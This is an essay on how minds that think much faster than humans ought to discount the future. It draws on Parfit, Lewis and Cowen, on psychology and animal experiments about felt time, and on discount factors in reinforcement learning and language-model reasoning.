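On Parfit's argument, the discount depends on how much the mind changes. A mind that repeats one thought for a month gets through 83 years of processing but ends as it began, so it has no more reason to discount than the frozen person. Subjective time tracks this change well only while the mind changes at an ordinary human pace. Podgorski notes that some possible agents would stay strongly connected to themselves throughout their lives. A digital mind with exact memories and settled values might be one of them, and could then run at any speed without caring less about its future.

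Connections need not fade steadily, either. In one of Podgorski's examples, a student will soon go through a phase of extreme socialism and then return to earlier views. The student has more in common with the later self than with the socialist one, and so should favour the later self. The philosopher Arif Ahmed raises a related problem about connections that fade at different speeds. Suppose half of them fade at 10% a year and half at 1%. Concern at first falls by 5.5% a year, but the faster-fading connections soon disappear and the rate approaches 1%. After 83 subjective years, 22% of the concern remains, whereas a steady 5.5% would have left 1%. A fast mind would therefore care considerably more about next month than its discounting over the next few hours suggests. A falling rate can also lead to dynamic inconsistency, in which a mind predictably reverses its earlier plans.

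A deeper objection is that weaker connections may not justify less concern. Jeff McMahan, who defends a view like Parfit's, imagines a twenty-year-old with a disease that will kill within five years. A cure would give sixty more years of good life but wipe out all memories and radically change the person's character. McMahan expects most people to doubt that taking it would be rational, and attributes this to the lack of connection with the person who would enjoy those years. Podgorski suspects that most people would take the cure. Those who hesitate may simply want to finish their present projects and spend time with the people they love now.

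In Podgorski's own test case, Jekyll must take a pill that removes his memories and alters his personality for a day, after which both return. He also needs an operation without anaesthetic, which will last one hour if he has it before taking the pill and two hours if he has it while the pill is working. If weak connections justify giving up decades of good life, they should also justify choosing the two hours, since the altered Jekyll will suffer them. Podgorski thinks it fairly clear that Jekyll should choose the one hour.

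If so, a fast mind that expects to be very different by next month may care less about its later self's new projects, but that difference wouldn't justify neglecting the later self's pain. Connectedness would then support a subjective discount on only some goods.

### The time traveller's watch

Time travel is another case in which the two clocks would differ. In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, the philosopher David Lewis (1976) distinguishes external time, which is time itself, from personal time, which is roughly what a traveller's wristwatch measures. Because a watch can go wrong, he defines personal time by its role in the traveller's life. It dates the stages of that life so that memories accumulate, food digests and hair grows as they do for everyone else. Lewis compares external time to distance as the crow flies and personal time to distance along a winding railway, where a place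 two miles to the east may be nine miles down the line.

Philosophers have used such journeys to study future bias, the preference for pains to be in the past and pleasures in the future. Karhu imagines travelling to the year 1350 tomorrow and suffering ten hours of pain on arrival. The pain lies centuries in the external past, yet the traveller has as much reason to dread it as if it were going to happen at home. In *What Time-travel Teaches Us About Future-Bias*, Miller (2021) reaches a similar verdict about painful dental surgery 300 years ago and concludes that the structure of time itself cannot justify future bias.

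Miller and Karhu disagree about whether personal time explains the bias. Miller would accept one unit of pain tomorrow to reduce yesterday's pain from seven units to five, which suggests that pain in the personal past still counts. But Karhu would readily add seven hours of pain to yesterday to avoid one hour tomorrow.

These journeys are weaker evidence about discounting than they seem, because they concern whether an event lies ahead or behind, whereas a discount rate concerns how far ahead it lies. *Against a Normative Asymmetry between Near- and Future-bias* argues against holding near bias and future bias to different standards, but even if both are equally reasonable, they could follow different clocks. Miller considers only journeys into the past. A jump forward would be more like the freezer case, which Karhu treats as circumstantial evidence.

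Lewis's definition is also hard to apply to fast minds. A time traveller's memories, hair and watch all advance together, so only one timeline fits them all. An emulation at k = 1,000 accumulates memories a thousand times faster than a human, while its hardware wears out at the ordinary rate. In one calendar month, it lives 83 years as measured by its memories, but one month as measured by its hardware. Lewis thinks mental continuity is mostly what unites the stages of a person, which favours measuring by memories, though this extends his definition to a case it was not made for.

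### Fuel for the astronauts

In a law review article, the economist Tyler Cowen (2007) uses relativity to argue against discounting altogether, an argument he first tried out in *The economics of relativity* on Marginal Revolution. Astronauts who travel at nearly the speed of light could return hardly older, millions of years later by Earth's calendar. If welfare that far in the future counts for practically nothing, mission control need not give them enough fuel to land safely. Cowen finds it odd, to say the least, to care less about people the faster they move.

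Suppose the trip takes a million years on Earth and five on board. At 1% per Earth year, a safe landing has a present weight with more than 4,000 zeros after the decimal point. Switching to ship time raises the weight to 95% for the astronauts, but the ground crew who meet them have lived on Earth all along, so their welfare still counts for practically nothing. If a fire broke out on the landing pad, mission control today would have to treat an astronaut's burns as serious and ignore the same burns on the person next to them. Cowen asks how the astronauts differ from anyone else alive at that date, and a neutralist can answer that they do not.

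A later and more playful version, *Moral relativity*, draws absurd consequences from discounting by applying it to a delay on which all observers agree. Physicists can compute one for any two events from the time t and the distance d between them:

τ = √(t² − d²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. The distance partly cancels the time. Polaris, the North Star, is about 440 light-years away, so for someone deciding in 2024, τ is zero for events there in 2464. Those events count as much as events on Earth today. One year later, τ is already about 30 years (the square root of 441² − 440²), and at 3% a year their weight has dropped to 41%. The formula is sound physics, but no one would choose it as a rule for caring about people. The post presents readers with a choice between longtermism, which gives future people full weight, a rescue fleet for distant aliens, and a quarrel with physicists.

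Both versions concern an impartial planner who weighs other people's welfare. A self-interested discounter can avoid the problem more easily by discounting by proper time, which is the time an ideal clock travelling with them would measure. All observers agree on the proper time along a given path. An astronaut who discounts this way sees the landing as five years away and has good reason to want the fuel. Mission control may disagree, as parties with different interests often do.

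However, this reply does not support the subjective clock. An emulation in a data centre travels the same path through space and time as the engineer who looks after it, so the same amount of proper time passes for both, whatever the value of k. An emulation that discounts by proper time therefore discounts by calendar time. *The Subject in Subjective Time* distinguishes proper time from subjective time, noting that its arguments about subjective time would still apply if special relativity were false.

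Cowen's objection does apply when thinking speed replaces velocity. Suppose an emulation at k = 1,000 and a human will both be in pain a month from now, and a doctor discounts each patient's welfare at 1% per year of that patient's subjective time. The human's pain keeps 99.9% of its weight and the emulation's keeps 43%, only because the emulation thinks faster. This is as odd as caring less about astronauts because they move quickly.

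### When the goal lies outside the agent

The arguments from connectedness and personal time apply to an agent's concern for its own future experiences, but many goals are about other things. If a mind wants to cure a disease, for example, a patient gets the same benefit from the cure however much the mind has experienced in the meantime.

In *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, Lloyd (2021) is one of the few philosophers to defend a moral discount for time itself. Lloyd imagines a person trapped for life in a bunker with two missiles. One will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days, and the other a town of 6,000 in seventy years. The person can stop only one. Many people who have discussed the case with Lloyd would save the smaller town.

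Suppose two prisoners with the same values face this choice, a human and an emulation at k = 1,000, and both discount other people's lives at 0.1% per year of their own subjective time. To the human, the 6,000 distant lives weigh as much as 5,594 present ones, so the human saves the larger town. To the emulation, the second missile is 70,000 subjective years away, so it would rather save a single person this week than all 6,000, even though nothing about the towns explains why it should disagree with the human.

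Lloyd measures the delay from the choice to the harm or benefit, regardless of how much the chooser experiences in between. Lloyd also argues that a discount for time is plausible only if the weight levels off above zero. If the weight never fell below one half, the emulation would count the 6,000 as at least 3,000. It would no longer sacrifice them for one person, but its speed alone would still lead it to choose the smaller town.

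Partiality is another possible ground for discounting other people's welfare. Many people think that parents may care more about their children than about strangers, and Mogensen argues that a society may likewise care more about the next generation than about remote descendants. The discount is based on relatedness, and time is only a proxy for it. Parfit objected that special relationships make no difference when an act would inflict grave harm, but Mogensen replies that they do. He concedes that such ties normally cover only some people, and so give no reason to discount the others. The argument works best for decisions that humanity makes as a whole, such as climate policy.

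Partiality toward closer descendants discounts the future by generation. Suppose concern halves with each generation. If descendants have children every 30 calendar years, the discount is about 2.3% a year. If they are emulations at k = 1,000 who reproduce every 30 subjective years, concern for the newest generation halves every 11 days. This holds even for a human ancestor, because the rate depends on the descendants' speed, not the ancestor's. For copies, the discount might vanish, since a new copy of an emulation shares all the original's memories and traits.

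A mind whose goal is about the world may still have a stake in how long the goal takes to achieve, because satisfying a desire is good for whoever has it. *Welfare and felt duration* describes a disagreement on this point between two philosophers who think welfare consists in getting what one wants. Chris Heathwood thinks it makes no difference how long someone wants a thing before getting it, so a fast mind loses nothing by spending 83 years of its own time wanting a cure before it arrives. Dale Dorsey thinks longer-held desires matter more, which means the long wait makes the success worth more. Neither view gives the mind a reason to settle for a lesser result today.

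### How long it lasts and how far off it is

A headache that lasts one hour by the wall clock might last 1,000 subjective hours for a mind at k = 1,000. Whether that makes it a thousand times worse is a separate question from whether it matters less because it starts next month. The table shows how the answers combine for a headache one calendar month away, with a discount rate of 3% a year. Badness is measured relative to an hour-long human headache today.

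| | Delay in calendar time | Delay in subjective time |
|---|---|---|
| **Length in wall-clock time** | 0.9975 | 0.08 |
| **Length in subjective time** | 997.5 | 82 |

If a fast mind measures both the delay before a headache and the headache's length in subjective time, it discounts next month's headache heavily but still has more reason to prevent it than a human has to prevent an ordinary one.

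*Welfare and felt duration* challenges the bottom row. It separates judged duration, a belief about how much time has passed, from felt duration, an experience of time as passing quickly or slowly. Six minutes of pain are no better for someone who believes they lasted five, so the belief cannot be what matters. Felt duration is also hard to define. Some animals seem to take in more moments per second than humans do. A light that flickers about 60 times a second looks steady to a human, while a pied flycatcher, a small songbird, can follow the flicker up to 146 times a second. But each creature's normal pace presumably feels neither fast nor slow to it. The paper examines two promising accounts of what felt duration is and finds that it does not plausibly make a pain worse on either account. It leans towards the view that wall-clock duration matters, though it leaves open that neither subjective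 nor wall-clock duration matters in itself.

*The Subject in Subjective Time* replies that welfare matters because it happens to someone, and should not be treated as a quantity of value stored in the universe. It favours the view that subjective time is the rate of a mind's processing relative to events around it. On this view, more happens to a faster mind in each wall-clock hour, including more pain.

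If this reply succeeds, it would show that a fast mind's month contains more good and bad experience, but it would give no reason to care less about what comes at the end of that month. The difference is clear in the case of a frozen century, which contains no experience but is still a long delay by the calendar.

If the doubts about felt duration are right, they somewhat weaken the case for a discount rate per subjective year, because that rate depends on how long a wait feels. They don't affect Parfit's argument, which depends on how much the mind changes during the wait. The amount of psychological change is therefore the most defensible basis for discounting in a fast mind's concern about its own future. It supports steep discounting of next month only if the mind will change a great deal by then, and only for goods that weaker psychological connections make less important.

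## What humans and animals show about discounting by felt time

An emulation would start with the discounting habits of the human it copies. If that human discounts by how long a delay feels, the emulation might disregard rewards a month away because a month would feel like a lifetime. Nobody can test this directly, since no human brain runs at k = 1,000. But a delay can feel longer or shorter than it is, and psychologists have used such mismatches to test whether people's choices follow felt time or calendar time.

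### Discount rates that fall with delay

People in experiments rarely discount the future at the constant rate that exponential discounting assumes. *Perception of Anticipatory Time in Temporal Discounting* (Kim and Zauberman, 2009) describes a 1981 study in which the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much extra they would want for delaying a 15-dollar lottery prize. They wanted an extra 15 dollars to wait three months, but only an extra 45 to wait a year. These answers imply annual discount rates of 277% and 139%, respectively.

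Psychologists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting, after the formula that usually describes it. A good worth V at delay t has a present worth of

V / (1 + ct)

where c sets how steep the discounting is. The discount rate at delay t is c/(1 + ct), which is high for short delays and falls as t grows.

A falling discount rate makes people reverse their plans. *The additive property of the inconsistency degree in intertemporal decision making* (Destefano and Martinez, 2010) illustrates this with a choice between 10 dollars today and 15 dollars in a week. With c = 1 per week, the 15 dollars is worth 7.50 now, so the person takes the 10. If both payments move a year further away, they are worth 19 cents and 28 cents now, and the person would rather wait the extra week. But when the year is up, the person takes the 10 dollars. This reversal is called dynamic inconsistency, and pigeons choosing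 between portions of food show it too. If an emulation at k = 1,000 discounted hyperbolically by its own time, it could make a plan at nine in the morning and abandon it before six that evening.

### A constant rate of felt time

Hyperbolic discounting might come from the way people judge delays. Many sensations grow more slowly than the things that cause them: a second candle brightens a dark room noticeably, but a twenty-first makes little difference. Suppose future time works the same way, so that a delay of t calendar years feels like

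τ = a · ln(1 + bt)

where a and b are constants. Someone who discounts at a constant rate ρ per unit of felt time then gives the good a weight of

exp(−ρτ) = exp(−aρ · ln(1 + bt)) = (1 + bt)^(−aρ)

because the exponential undoes the logarithm. If aρ happens to equal 1, this is exactly the hyperbola above. Mitra and Srivastava, in *Changes in time preference may simply be induced by changes in time*, set out this derivation, which goes back to Taiki Takahashi in 2005. Someone could therefore look inconsistent by the calendar while discounting at a perfectly steady rate by felt time.

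In Thaler's study, people treated 15 dollars now as equal to 30 in three months or 60 in a year, so value halved in the first three months and halved again over the next nine. Discounting at a constant rate in felt time fits these answers only if the last nine months of the year feel as long as the first three.

Zauberman, Kim and colleagues (2009), in *Discounting Time and Time Discounting*, measured how long future delays seem. Participants marked a point on a line from "very short" to "very long". In one experiment, different groups judged delays of three months, one year and three years. In another, the same people judged twelve delays from 3 to 36 months. Felt delays grew more slowly than calendar delays. When the researchers recalculated discount rates using felt time, the rates for most delays no longer fell as the delay lengthened.

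Participants might have squeezed the longer delays together because the line had fixed ends, so Kim and Zauberman repeated the experiment with an on-screen bar that participants could lengthen without limit. The 66 students also said how much they would want for postponing a 75-dollar gift certificate. Felt delay grew roughly as the 0.72 power of calendar delay, which makes a year feel 2.7 times as long as three months instead of four times. The students' average discount rate fell from 119% a year at a delay of three months to 41% at three years when measured in calendar time, but only from 75% to 53% when measured in felt time.

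This much compression explains much, but not all, of Thaler's result. People who wanted 30 dollars in three months wanted 60 in a year. If they had discounted at a constant rate over calendar time, they would have wanted 240. If they had discounted at a constant rate over felt time, and a year felt 2.7 times as long as three months, they would have wanted about 98.

The most careful version used real money and shorter delays. In a London laboratory, 178 people chose between £100 now and larger sums up to a year later, and each had a 5% chance of receiving one of their choices. Their discount rates ranged from 57% to 110% a year in calendar time and fell sharply with delay. The rates were between 12% and 25% when calculated in felt time, with no reliable difference between delays of one week and one year. People were still more impatient when the earlier payment came today than when it came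 tomorrow, so part of their impatience was specific to payments available today. Predicting how an emulation would inherit that part requires knowing whether its "today" lasts 24 hours of clock time or, at k = 1,000, 86 seconds.

### Doubts about the measurements

Bröder and Krauß (2026) demonstrate a weakness in the line-marking method in *Nailing Down the Perceptual Explanation of the Date/Delay Effect in Temporal Discounting*. They asked 98 people to rate a period on a ten-point scale from "very short" to "very long". Those who saw "3 h and 50 min" gave higher ratings than those who saw "2 and a half days". Presumably each group compared its period with others of the same kind, so differences in ratings between groups need not reflect differences in felt time. This objection is weaker when each person judges every delay, as in Kim and Zauberman's experiment.

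Discount rates may also seem to fall because people pay little attention to delay. Ebert and Prelec (2007), in *The Fragility of Time*, found in four studies that choices respond too weakly to the length of a delay, and that small changes in the task easily shift the response. Money differs because people attend to it by default. Someone who barely notices the difference between one year and two will seem to have a falling discount rate, however they perceive time. Jang and Urminsky, in *Cross Period Impatience*, offer another explanation, that people become more impatient when they think of two payments as falling in different financial periods. Some groups don't show a falling rate at all. Steffen Andersen and colleagues reported in 2014 that Danish adults choosing between real payments discounted at a nearly constant rate in calendar time.

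An observer cannot tell from choices alone whether an agent has a high discount rate or feels the delay as long, because the formula uses only the product of the two. Mitra and Srivastava simulate an agent that can have 100 now or 150 in a year. If the agent discounts at 41% a year, it is indifferent between the two. If the year feels like a year and a half, the same agent will almost always take the 100. An observer who assumes that a year feels like a year would conclude that the agent's discount rate had risen to 61%.

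### Attempts to speed up the felt clock

A stronger test is to change how long a delay feels and check whether patience changes too. In *Space, Time, and Intertemporal Preferences* (Kim, Zauberman and Bettman, 2012), people who had been thinking about a longer distance in space judged the same future delay to be longer and were less willing to wait. In an experiment that Kim and Zauberman describe, heterosexual men looked at photographs of either lingerie models or landscapes. The men who saw the models judged all future delays to be longer and discounted more steeply, and the change in felt time statistically accounted for part of the change in discounting.

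People also discount less when a delay is given as a date ("3 April") than as a number of days ("80 days"), even if both mean the same day. Bröder and Krauß asked participants to quickly compare the lengths of two periods, one given as a date and the other as a number of days. The period given as a date seemed about 17% shorter in their first study, with 140 people, and 7% shorter in the second, with 80. The second figure is more reliable because the first study used too narrow a range of differences between the periods and always asked for the shorter one, which might have led people simply to pick the date.

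These methods change people's judgements about the future without making them think faster. Trains of clicks come closer to changing the speed factor k. In *Speeding Up an Internal Clock in Humans?* (1996), Penton-Voak, Edwards and colleagues played people about five seconds of clicks, at 5 or 25 a second, and found that what followed felt longer, as if an internal clock had begun to tick faster. According to an article in The Psychologist, researchers at Manchester then tested whether clicks also speed up information processing, and found that people responded faster after clicks in tasks such as spotting which of four boxes contained a cross. That gives a small, brief increase in something like k, but these experiments did not measure patience.

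*How did it get so late so soon?* (Park and Capra, 2017) measured both felt time and discounting. In the study, 138 people listened to a metronome through headphones at 55, 60 or 65 beats a minute while they estimated intervals of 12 to 34 seconds and chose between a payment in one week and a larger one later. The fastest beat raised discount rates by about 9 percentage points, from roughly 45% a year. If felt time had sped up in proportion to the beat, by 8% to 18%, a constant discount rate per unit of felt time would have raised annual rates by 4 to 8 points. But participants' time estimates hardly changed. The groups' estimates differed only after the researchers adjusted for how each person had judged time beforehand, and even then only weakly. The beat may have made people impatient in some other way, perhaps by making them tense.

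Drug experiments give conflicting results on whether a faster internal clock makes people more impatient. Park and Capra report that drugs that boost the brain chemical dopamine speed up the internal clock, and drugs that block it slow the clock. In a 2010 experiment by Alex Pine and colleagues, levodopa, which boosts dopamine, made volunteers choose smaller, earlier payments more often. Amphetamine also boosts dopamine, but the 36 healthy volunteers who took it in a 2002 experiment by Harriet de Wit and colleagues discounted delayed money less. Both drugs also affect motivation and attention, so neither experiment isolates the clock's effect.

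The clearest near-null result comes from Lukinova and Erlich (2021), in *Quantifying the contribution of individual variation in timing to delay-discounting*. They measured how 50 students judged intervals of seconds to minutes, and had them make two sets of choices between rewards, one with delays of seconds and one with delays of days. They expected a student's internal clock to affect choices about short waits that the student had to sit through, but not choices about days. It explained a little of the difference between the two kinds of choice, but its overall contribution was nominal. Kim and Zauberman, however, found that people who judged delays of one and three months to be longer also discounted more steeply (a correlation of 0.31), while impulsiveness questionnaires did not predict discounting. The two results are compatible if timing seconds and minutes has little to do with judging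 how long a delay of months is.

Sitting through a wait also changes how it feels. In *Waiting in inter-temporal choice tasks affects discounting and subjective time perception*, Xu, Vincent and Gonzalez-Vallejo (2020) offered people a small coin at once or a bigger one that fell slowly down the screen. Some waited after each choice, while others did all their waiting at the end. Those who waited after each choice discounted more, and their felt time curved the other way, with each further second feeling longer than the one before. An emulation that sits through a month at full speed is in the same position, but its wait lasts 83 subjective years.

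### Why felt time and patience might go together

Two theories derive felt time and discounting from the same source. In Namboodiri, Mihalas and colleagues (2013), in *A general theory of intertemporal decision-making and the perception of time*, an animal tries to collect as much reward per minute as it can, but remembers only a limited stretch of its past. Let T be the length of that stretch and R the reward it contained. Faced with several options, each offering a reward r after a delay t, the animal should choose the one with the highest

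(R + r) / (T + t)

This is the average reward rate over the remembered past and the coming wait together. An immediate reward that gives the same average as the delayed one has a size of

(r − at) / (1 + t/T)

where a = R/T is the animal's recent rate of reward. The subtraction is the opportunity cost: while it waits, the animal misses what it would usually have earned. The division produces hyperbolic discounting, and a shorter memory makes it steeper. If the animal also judges time so that value divided by felt time gives the correct gain in reward rate, a delay of t must feel like

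t / (1 + t/T)

so the memory window T sets the curve of felt time as well. With T = 10 minutes, a ten-minute wait feels like five, and no wait can ever feel longer than ten.

The theory accounts for several known findings, for instance that impulsive people stop too early when they try to reproduce an interval. In a simulation where two of the three rewards on offer were poor, the theory's rule earned more than ten times as much as ordinary hyperbolic or exponential discounting. It would even rank a loss of one cent above a slower gain of ten cents, because the next chance of five dollars then came sooner.

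How steeply a fast mind discounts the future depends on what limits its memory window. Suppose a human-speed mind with a window of T = 10 minutes and no other source of reward values a prize ten minutes away at half its size. If a copy running 1,000 times faster (k = 1,000) can remember only the same amount of experience, its window is 0.6 seconds and it values the prize at 0.1% of its size. If its window is still ten calendar minutes, it values the prize at half. Namboodiri and colleagues argue that the window should suit the pace at which the surroundings change, since an animal should not judge an hour in summer by its memories of winter. A fast mind in slowly changing surroundings should then keep a long memory and discount by calendar time. Its speed can still make it impatient through opportunity cost if it earns a thousand times as much per hour as its slower original.

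*Memory shapes time perception and intertemporal choices* (Ortega and Tishby, 2016) connects felt time to how much a mind learns. In their model, an agent alternates between acting and observing, and felt time is the number of bits by which its memory changes. An afternoon in a new city feels long because the visitor has so much to take in. To test the idea, Ortega and Tishby simulated agents playing two-armed slot machines. An agent that already knew the odds had nothing to learn, so its memory did not change and it registered no passing time. The simulations produced exponential or hyperbolic discounting, depending on how an agent modelled its world.

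On this account, a fast mind waiting for a slow world might feel very little time pass. At k = 1,000, a surgeon's answer that takes ten seconds arrives after nearly three subjective hours but brings no more new information than it would bring anyone else. But the model leaves out what the mind learns by thinking while it waits. A mind that spent those hours proving theorems would change a great deal, and Parfit's argument about fading connections would apply to it too.

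### Do faster animals wait less?

Animals offer a natural experiment because some live faster than others. In 2013, Kevin Healy and colleagues compared 34 vertebrate species and found that small animals and those with a fast metabolism tend to perceive faster flicker. If such animals experience more per second and discount the future by felt time, they should be less willing to wait.

Among primates, small species wait less. In a common test, researchers offer an animal two pieces of food now or six after a delay, and lengthen the delay until the animal chooses each option equally often. Cotton-top tamarins, which weigh about a pound, wait around 8 seconds, and chimpanzees wait about two minutes. Jeffrey Stevens compared 13 primate species in 2014 and found that waiting times rose with a combined measure of body mass, brain size, lifespan and home range size.

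Those four traits vary together so closely that the comparison cannot show which of them matters. A small animal uses up its energy reserves quickly, so a missed meal is more dangerous for it. It also tends to die sooner, which gives it less reason to invest in the future. Both hazards justify discounting regardless of felt time.

Foraging can affect how long animals wait, even among species of similar size. Common marmosets are closely related to tamarins and about the same size, but they wait nearly twice as long, around 14 seconds. Stevens and colleagues suggested in 2005 that diet explains the difference. Marmosets gnaw holes in bark and wait for gum to ooze out, whereas tamarins catch insects, which escape if the tamarin hesitates.

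The sizes of the differences don't fit the felt-time explanation either. The pied flycatcher, whose vision is among the fastest known in birds, follows flicker only about 2.4 times as fast as a human does, but chimpanzees wait 15 times as long as tamarins. Birds generally see faster flicker than primates, yet one grey parrot learned to wait up to 15 minutes for a better treat. Within a species, patience also depends on the reward. Most humans will wait months for money, but when Alexandra Rosati and colleagues offered humans and chimpanzees two snacks now or six in two minutes, the humans waited less often than the chimpanzees.

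Animals may also look more impatient than they are. Namboodiri and colleagues note that animals typically ignore the pause between receiving one reward and being offered the next. Experimenters often lengthen this pause after a small, quick reward, so that choosing that reward saves no time overall. An animal that ignores the pause will choose the small reward anyway, following a rule that would serve it well in the wild.

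### Discounting by generations

Evolution might also tie patience to the length of a generation. Rogers derived a discount rate of ln(2) per generation from kinship. A mother shares half her genes with her daughter, so two units of benefit to the daughter do the mother's genes as much good as one unit to herself. If the daughter benefits one generation later, value halves each generation, which is a discount rate of 2% a year if a generation lasts 35 years. The same model predicts that young adults discount faster than older adults.

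Later work has cast doubt on Rogers's figure of 2%. In a 2008 comment, the economists Arthur Robson and Balázs Szentes accepted his basic way of deriving preferences from evolution, but showed that his formula does not produce a stable evolutionary outcome. They also showed that his result depends on parents making a particular kind of transfer to their children, which they need not make, so the 2% does not follow. Measured human rates are typically above 10% a year, as Jason Collins points out in a blog post on Rogers. A later paper, *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers*, models discounting as dependent on survival, fertility and growth, and concludes that rates are probably high in youth, lower in middle age and high again in old age.

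The generational rate is also far too low to explain how animals behave in the laboratory. A tamarin that is indifferent between two pieces of food now and six in eight seconds discounts the later food by two-thirds. If value halved every generation, the same discount would take more than one and a half generations.

The halving disappears for minds that copy themselves whole, as Hanson pointed out. Population growth can still favour discounting, because an early copy has more time to multiply than a late one. In a stable population of copies, evolution would favour a discount rate of zero. If the population doubled every month, as in Hanson's em economy, it would favour a discount rate equal to the population's growth rate, or 0.83% per subjective year at k = 1,000. Even this rate depends on population growth, which happens in calendar time unless faster thinking speeds it up.

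### From a few per cent to a thousandfold

Some of the experiments change felt time by a fifth at most. In others, people judged a year to be 2.7 times as long as three months. To apply these results to an emulation at k = 1,000, we have to decide where speed enters the discounting formula. As a group, the students Kim and Zauberman tested discounted roughly as 1/(1 + 0.72t), with t in years. The table applies this curve to a good that arrives in one calendar month.

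| What speed does to the felt delay | Formula | Weight of the good |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: a month still seems like a month | 1/(1 + 0.72t) | 94% |
| The mind counts 83 years, then compresses them as a human would | 1/(1 + 0.72kt) | 1.6% |
| The mind compresses the month first, then feels it a thousand times over | 1/(1 + 0.72t)^k | less than one part in 10^25 |

All three rows give the same result for a human, so experiments on people at ordinary speed cannot distinguish them. In the second row, doubling the speed again only halves the weight, so a very large prize could still be worth waiting for. In the third, doubling the speed squares a weight that is already tiny.

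A new emulation would probably start near the first row. People judge the length of "a month" quickly, from a lifetime of months, and speeding up the emulation wouldn't immediately change that habit. After living through one or two accelerated months, the emulation would know how long they feel, and might move towards the second row. How far it would move is a guess, because the students never judged a delay longer than three years, and the second row extrapolates their curve to 83 years.

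## Which clock is built into artificial agents

An emulation would inherit its sense of time from a human, but someone has to decide how a trained agent counts delay. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each step, it observes its surroundings, acts and receives a reward, which is often zero. The discount factor, γ, is a number no greater than 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so a reward n steps away counts for γⁿ of its size. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its size.

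As a rule of thumb, the agent looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, and later rewards hardly affect what it does. If a step lasts Δt seconds, this horizon in wall-clock time is about

Δt / (1 − γ)

| Steps per second | γ per step | Horizon in steps | Horizon in wall-clock time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 100 | 100 seconds |
| 10 | 0.99 | 100 | 10 seconds |
| 10 | 0.999 | 1,000 | 100 seconds |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.1 seconds |
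| 1,000 | 0.99999 | 100,000 | 100 seconds |

Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, distinguish algorithmic time, which counts an agent's steps, from the physical time of its surroundings. They point out that if designers shorten the steps without changing the discount factor γ, the agent becomes "increasingly short-sighted". For example, if an engineer gives a robot a camera and motors that run ten times faster but keeps the same γ, the robot's horizon in physical time shrinks to a tenth.

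But each step is one action, no matter how much the agent thinks before taking it. An agent that acts once a second still has a horizon of 100 seconds if a faster processor lets it compute 1,000 times as much between actions. The horizon shrinks only if the agent uses its speed to act more often.

### Discounting by elapsed time

The repair is to discount by seconds instead of steps. In continuous-time reinforcement learning, which researchers worked out in the 1990s, the total that an agent tries to maximise is

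∫ γ^t · r(t) dt

where t is the time in seconds and r(t) is the reward per second. An agent that acts in steps of Δt seconds comes close to this if its discount factor per step is γ^Δt and its reward per step is r·Δt. With 0.99 per second and ten steps a second, the discount factor per step is 0.99^0.1, or about 0.999.

When the time step changes, rescaling the rewards matters as much as rescaling γ. Suppose a robot receives 1 unit of reward per step for staying on its feet, but can end the run by pressing a button that gives it 500. At one step a second and γ = 0.99, staying up is worth about 100, so the robot should press the button. At ten steps a second, with γ correctly reset to 0.999 but the reward left at 1 unit per step, staying up is worth about 1,000, so the robot should not press it, even though its situation is the same. Cutting the reward to 0.1 per step brings the value back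 to about 100.

Many agents also take actions of unequal length. The standard framework for such actions, the semi-Markov decision process, multiplies the value of what follows an action by γ^τ, where τ is the action's duration. Suppose a delivery robot with γ = 0.99 can either wait for a lift, one action lasting 60 seconds, or climb the stairs in 20 one-second actions. If it discounts by elapsed time in seconds, the delivery keeps 55% of its value by lift and 82% by stairs. If it discounts once per action, the delivery keeps 99% by lift and still 82% by stairs, because a long action reduces the value no more than a short one.

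Even with γ reset, a faster agent may learn badly. Q-learning, a common method, estimates the value of taking each possible action now and acting well afterwards. An action that lasts only a millisecond barely changes that value. If turning left is better than turning right by 1 unit per second, the two differ by 0.001 over a millisecond, and an estimate that is off by 0.01 can easily reverse their ranking. Tallec and colleagues prove that in the limit of infinitely short steps, these estimates contain no information about which action is best.

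They also trained simulated walkers and pendulums at several step lengths. With a standard method and a rescaled γ, performance at short steps got worse on two tasks and less steady on another. Their own method, which learns the advantage of an action per unit of time, was more robust on most tasks, though not clearly on a simulated cheetah. It has to be given the length of each step.

Other parts of the agent also depend on how long each time step lasts. An agent that explores by occasionally trying a random action will explore little when steps are very short, because the random actions average out. A store of past experience with a fixed number of entries covers less wall-clock time when entries are added faster, much like the limited memory window in Namboodiri and colleagues' theory of animal impatience. A sped-up agent may therefore look impatient only because it learned poorly.

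### What γ leaves open

The discount factor, γ, is part of the training procedure. It determines which behaviour training reinforces, but the finished agent doesn't have to calculate a discount, and its preferences in new situations may not match γ.

In a maze with a single prize and no risk along the way, the shortest path is best for every discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so agents trained at 0.9 and 0.999 can learn the same route. That training does not determine how either agent would choose between a small prize nearby and a larger one further away. Conversely, an agent trained without discounting can still learn to hurry if its training runs always end after a fixed number of steps.

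Language models may also pick up preferences from human writing, which is full of interest rates, deadlines and impatient people, and which they learn to predict before reinforcement learning begins. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ = 1, which means no discounting. Yet *EconEvals* (2025) finds that when language models choose between money now and money later on a user's behalf, their choices imply interest rates of 3.8% to 11.4% a year. If their developers followed the usual practice, these models learned to discount money even though their training didn't discount rewards. The comparison is loose, because γ applies to delay within an answer, while the interest rate applies to delay in the user's life.

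### The price of a token

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a reasoning model writes many of them before giving its answer. In typical training, the model receives a single reward at the end if the answer is correct. Without discounting (γ = 1), a correct answer receives the same reward after 100 tokens as after 100,000, so the reward does not favor brevity.

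Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ once per reasoning token. On a set of school maths problems, this shortened one model's answers by 22% and another's by 13% with practically no change in accuracy. For each model, they chose the setting that shortened answers most without lowering accuracy in training, so the result shows only that some discounts are harmless. They left the final answer undiscounted because discounting everything lowered accuracy by up to one percentage point, as the model sometimes saved tokens by dropping zeros from long numbers.

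If the discount factor γ is close enough to 1, the best strategy provably maximises the chance of being right first, and only then keeps the reasoning short. Below some threshold, it favours shorter reasoning even when that lowers accuracy. Suppose a model can reason for 1,000 tokens and be right 90% of the time, or for 200 tokens and be right 80% of the time. The longer reasoning is better if γ is close enough to 1, and the shorter is better if γ is low enough.

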